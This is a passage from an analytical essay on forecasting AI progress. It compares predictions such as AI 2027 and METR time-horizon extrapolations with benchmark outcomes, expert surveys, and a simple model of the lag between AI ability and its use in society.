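| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

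These are good forecasts for a fast-moving field, at least on the benchmarks, and they did not require a theory of an explosion. People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so their accuracy gave little support to either group's view of the 2030s.

Time-horizon data from 2026 have the same limitation. If the 80 per cent horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months puts it at about 1.9 hours in April 2026. The accelerating curve gives 2.4 hours, and METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives 0.9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the actual figure on 20 April was 1.5 hours. This is between the two exponentials and well below the accelerating curve, although METR had changed its set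 of tasks in the meantime. An accelerating curve would also give 1.5 hours if its first doubling took about five and a half months instead of four and a half, so we cannot tell from this figure which shape is right.

Other forecasts for 2026 were too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January prediction of the 50 per cent horizon already looked clearly too low by early March. Later in the year it became less clear whether such forecasts were too low, partly because of the slower growth inside OpenAI between June and October that Naam reported. A horizon forecast can also be right for one set of tasks and badly wrong for another. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 the 50 per cent horizon would be years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new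 ideas, but that the 90 per cent horizon would be only hours or days.

### The phase that nobody has observed

By December 2026 none of these results had tested the explosion itself. *AI 2027* puts the superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence later that year. The gradings cover the period before the superhuman coder, when people still direct the research and companies keep adding hardware. Von Foerster's population curve also beat conventional projections for decades because the conditions behind it held, and it failed when they changed.

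In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned against the view that the faster growth of time horizons since 2024 was the start of an explosion. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones that nobody expects to accelerate towards infinity, and companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same rate. He also worried that METR might have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to create and to time. Researchers could then lose the measurement just when they might need it to tell whether the horizon was heading for infinity.

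METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would rise by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median probability was 20 per cent among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8 per cent among ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. Both groups thought that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to accelerate, and neither expected faster hardware growth to contribute much.

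The two groups' forecasts moved closer when METR asked them to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5 per cent. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still be doubtful. The experts' answer is broadly in line with Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which gave a 60 per cent chance of at least this much acceleration once AI can replace human researchers. Neither figure comes from observing such a period, so their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate. METR calls the results only suggestive, since there were 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

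### Does more detail make a better forecast?

titotal's most general complaint was that the AI 2027 model had too many parameters. A version of the time-horizon method with all its adjustments has nine, and the method based on RE-Bench has about five more. METR had only 11 data points, and two curves with three parameters each could already fit those points while predicting completely different futures. In such a model the data determine very little, so the forecasters' guesses determine most of the result.

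The argument for detailed models is that leaving out an influence also means guessing its effect. A plain exponential for the time horizon assumes that hardware, staff and AI's help will combine to keep the doubling time constant. The five-year correction of December 2025 came from working through such influences one at a time, and outsiders could check it because the project publishes its models. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its author, who had disagreed with the accelerating curve before titotal's critique appeared, set the curve's probability to about zero in the program.

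Forecasts made without explicit equations can also contain unnoticed contradictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected an 80 per cent horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but gave even odds of reaching eight hours only by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes little more than one doubling. The two medians may come from different people, but plotting them on a growth curve would have revealed that they implied a sudden and drastic slowdown.

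So far the added detail has been more useful for finding mistakes than for predicting dates. The published gradings compare reality with *AI 2027*, not with a plain exponential from the same starting point, so they cannot show whether the extra parameters improved the predictions. The three-parameter version of the latest model gives nearly the same date as the full one. The full model is more informative after that date, because the simple one contains no feedback and cannot distinguish a slowdown from an explosion. However, the project has the least data about that later period. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not trust the model very much on the date of the automated coder, and trusted it even less on the speed of takeoff.

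### From ability to effects

Nearly all of these simulators forecast what AI will be able to do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They still call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence.

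A small addition to the equations shows how much this could matter. Let U be the use that society makes of AI, and suppose that it moves towards ability A at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

dU/dt = A − U

If both start at 1 and A follows dA/dt = A², then just before t = 1, A has grown a millionfold while U has grown only about 13-fold. U also becomes infinite at t = 1, but it grows only as the logarithm of A. So a forecaster could predict the growth in ability perfectly and still be badly wrong about its effects.

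The superforecasters in METR's survey reasoned in a similar way. Their median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, was below 0.5 per cent, while the experts' medians were above 18 per cent. The gap remained even when AI was assumed to accelerate threefold or tenfold, because the superforecasters expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

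This argument is weaker against an explosion confined to AI research, because the companies that build the models also use them and can adopt a better one without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to change. Even outside AI companies, the lag may be shorter than people assume. Anthropic's Claude Code reached annualised revenue of over 2.5 billion dollars nine months after its release. Respondents to the 2025 survey were unusually optimistic about AI, but they still expected little more than half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned.
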